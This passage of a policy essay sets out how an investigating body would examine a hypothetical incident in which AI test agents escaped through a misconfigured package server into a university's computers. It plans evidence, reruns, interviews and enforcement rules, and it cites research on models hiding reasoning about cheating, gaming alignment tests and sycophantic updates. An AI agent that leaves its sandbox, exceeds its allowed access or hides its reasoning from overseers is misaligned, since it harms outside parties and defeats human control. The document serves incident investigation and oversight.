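| Tool information | The package server's version, permissions, errors and state before, during and after the incident | Why the agents could reach the university |
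| Organisational records | Safeguards, approvals and procedures for escalating alerts | Why staff left the route open and closed the alert |

The team needs the uneventful runs as well, because comparing them with the others may reveal what prompted some agents to leave. It also needs the full history of changes to the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial by itself.

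A laboratory that routinely deletes records has little time to preserve evidence of an incident. The same paper reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If a laboratory applied a 30-day limit to its test runs, it would have no records left to preserve from an incident it discovered two months after it happened.

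The framework divides cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. An agent might overlook a notice that the computers belonged to a university, or read the notice and assume that the university was part of the test. It might also recognise the computers as off limits and continue, or intend to stop and send the wrong command. Clearer labels could help with the first two errors but probably not with the third. These categories describe observable conduct, and using them doesn't require assuming that an agent thinks like a person.

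### A 45-day schedule

The team has the same 45 days as an NRC incident team, but must issue an interim report on day 10.

| Day | Work |
|---|---|
| 0 | The laboratory stops the runs, starts the hold and notifies the investigating body and the regulator |
| 1 | The body signs the charter and appoints the team |
| 2 | The team arrives and checks for other open routes and other uses of the model |
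| 3 | It traces 100 of the university's job records to transcripts, to test whether it has the full set |
| 4 to 6 | It interviews the researcher on call, the infrastructure staff and the university's administrator |
| 7 and 8 | Members read a random sample of transcripts, and AI tools start on the rest |
| 9 | The laboratory and the university check the draft facts |
| 10 | The interim report gives the established facts, gaps in the evidence and urgent recommendations |
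| 11 to 20 | The team reruns the agents, changing one condition at a time |
| 21 to 25 | It reviews the model's training and interviews managers |
| 26 to 32 | It repeats part of the AI analysis with a second model and resolves contradictions |
| 33 to 36 | It agrees on causes and drafts recommendations without the laboratory |
| 37 to 41 | The laboratory and the university comment in writing, and the body decides on redactions |
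| 42 to 44 | The body's members vote on the report |
| 45 | The body publishes the final report and the comments |

The schedule is tight, since METR's separate study of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express. The body may therefore extend the final report's deadline if it publishes its reasons, but it cannot postpone the interim report.

If the body withholds evidence, it publishes a list describing what it left out. METR included a similar table in its study, showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing information METR had agreed to withhold, so such a list is of limited help to readers.

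### How AI evidence differs from a reactor or a car

Investigators can restart an AI agent from the same point hundreds of times, which they cannot do with a real crash. Reruns show how often the agent behaves in a certain way, but may not reproduce the original event. A model's output usually involves some randomness, websites change, and the agents in this case may have influenced one another. If an agent makes a particular choice in 1% of runs, the probability that 100 independent reruns all miss it is

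0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

So even if the agents never leave again in the reruns, the team shouldn't conclude that their behaviour was a fluke. Before starting the reruns, it should decide how rare the behaviour could be and still matter, and then plan enough reruns to detect it at that rate.

The team also can't tell from a harmful action alone what caused it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an online essay, argues that a model may have benign reasons for such an action, and that researchers who looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The team could test for a benign cause by adding a notice to half the reruns, stating clearly that only university staff may use the computers. If the agents then stayed off the computers, they had probably misunderstood the limits of the test. If they continued, the team would examine their training more closely.

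The agents' written reasoning is useful but doesn't always reflect how they reached their decisions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. The training specialist therefore has to find out whether the laboratory ever trained this model on the content of its reasoning.

Logs can be unreliable even if nobody has tampered with them. Wijk and colleagues attributed some of the gaps in their transcripts to resets of the software containers the agents ran in. The invented team can compare the laboratory's transcripts with the university's logs.

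The team will need AI tools to analyse 600 long transcripts, and the tools will make mistakes. In the OpenAI investigation, the AI analysts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The team can measure such errors by having members read a random sample before they see the AI's labels. If people find 25 intrusions in the sample and the AI finds only 20 of them, its total for all 600 transcripts is probably too low. A model from a second developer may catch some errors, but it could miss the same things as the first. The team would run it on the laboratory's premises to keep the transcripts there.

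After an incident, a laboratory may still be running the same model for customers or in other tests, whereas a damaged reactor stays in one place. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that when Anthropic disclosed further incidents in October 2026, the government's Super Intelligence Force repeated the company's assurance that the activity had stopped. Investigators should check such an assurance themselves. The invented team asks for a list of every place the model runs and searches the records from each for similar conduct.

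### One finding, from evidence to a tested repair

*Evidence.* The package server's settings show that an engineer turned on forwarding three weeks before the incident so that another group could install a program. Nobody told the staff who ran the tests. In 200 reruns with forwarding on, agents reached an outside system 14 times. In 200 reruns with forwarding off, they tried in 12 but never succeeded.

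*Finding and cause.* The agents could reach the university because the package server forwarded their requests. The root cause was that the laboratory let staff change shared servers without approval from the people responsible for the tests. The agents' tendency to try to reach outside systems was a contributing factor and needs its own recommendation.

*Recommendation.* Within 30 days, the laboratory's head of infrastructure should block outside addresses on every server that the test environments share. Any exception should need written approval from the head of testing.

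*Test of the repair.* An engineer from the investigating body runs a simple program that tries to reach outside addresses through each shared server. She also requests an exception without the required approval, to see whether the laboratory refuses it. The team then repeats the original task 300 times. If no agent escapes, the team can be 95% confident that the true escape rate under these conditions is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce 300 runs without an escape only about 5% of the time.

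This test covers the server but not the agents' willingness to leave, which is harder to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that a developer's training may only have taught its models to game alignment tests. The body should therefore use tasks that the laboratory has never seen to test any change in training.

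### Three enforcement rules applied to the incident

Suppose the laboratory had assured the regulator that its tests had no internet access. That assurance may be a violation. The logs show that the researcher on call closed the alert after 40 seconds, but not that she had dealt with dozens of false alarms that week or that her manager had told her to stop interrupting weekend runs. She is the person most likely to tell the team this.

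Under immediate enforcement, the regulator opens a case on day 1 and may use anything the safety team collects. It can secure evidence before memories fade, and the university sees a prompt response. A quick fine may also deter other developers from making careless assurances. But the researcher has good reason to hire a lawyer and say as little as possible. The team might then blame her inattention and recommend more training, when the laboratory needed a better alarm and different instructions from management.

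Under **deferral until the report**, the regulator waits until day 45. The team gets the first interviews, and the regulator later receives a much better technical account than it could have produced alone. Deferral by itself doesn't protect the researcher, because the regulator may use her statement on day 46. The report might also become the case against the laboratory, which therefore has a reason to dispute every sentence and delay publication. While the regulator waits, the people involved can agree on a story, and a legal deadline for enforcement may pass.

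**Parallel inquiries with separated testimony.** The regulator starts its own inquiry on day 1 with its own staff. Both inquiries receive copies of the same logs, emails and settings, but the safety team does not share its interviews with the regulator or the laboratory's managers. The researcher can therefore describe the manager's instruction with less fear of punishment. The regulator can still compare the laboratory's assurance with the server's settings without her statement.

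Parallel inquiries are the best choice here. The regulator can establish most of what happened from the records, so it loses little by giving up access to the safety team's interviews, which that team needs to understand the human decisions. This arrangement costs more, and witnesses may have to give two interviews. It also needs a law to keep the testimony separate, and even then some witnesses won't trust it. Lawyers may also argue over whether the regulator found an email by itself or because someone leaked an interview.

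The charter therefore includes this rule for suspected violations:

> A member who sees signs of a violation tells the team's lawyer and does not investigate it further. If the signs appear in existing records, the lawyer identifies those records to the regulator within two days. The lawyer does not pass on interviews, interview notes or the team's analysis. If the suspicion comes only from an interview, the lawyer passes on only what the regulator needs to prevent serious and imminent harm.

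The exception matters under all three rules because some safety orders can't wait. Suppose the team discovers on day 2 that the same package server supports an agent that customers are using. Every hour of delay gives that agent another chance to enter someone else's system. The team should tell the regulator immediately, and the regulator should order the laboratory to block the route that day.

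To issue the order, the regulator needs evidence of a danger, but it doesn't have to know who caused it or whether anyone broke the law. If it had to prove a violation first, immediate enforcement could be too slow, and deferral would leave the route open for weeks. Under separated testimony, if the researcher were the only person who had mentioned a second open route, the team would pass on the route's location but not her name or the rest of her interview.

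An urgent order can be wrong, and stopping a product may harm its customers, so the order should cover only the dangerous function, expire after a short period unless the regulator renews it, and entitle the laboratory to a quick hearing. The laboratory should copy the server before changing it if copying takes only minutes. If copying would take a day, it should close the route first and record what evidence it may have lost.
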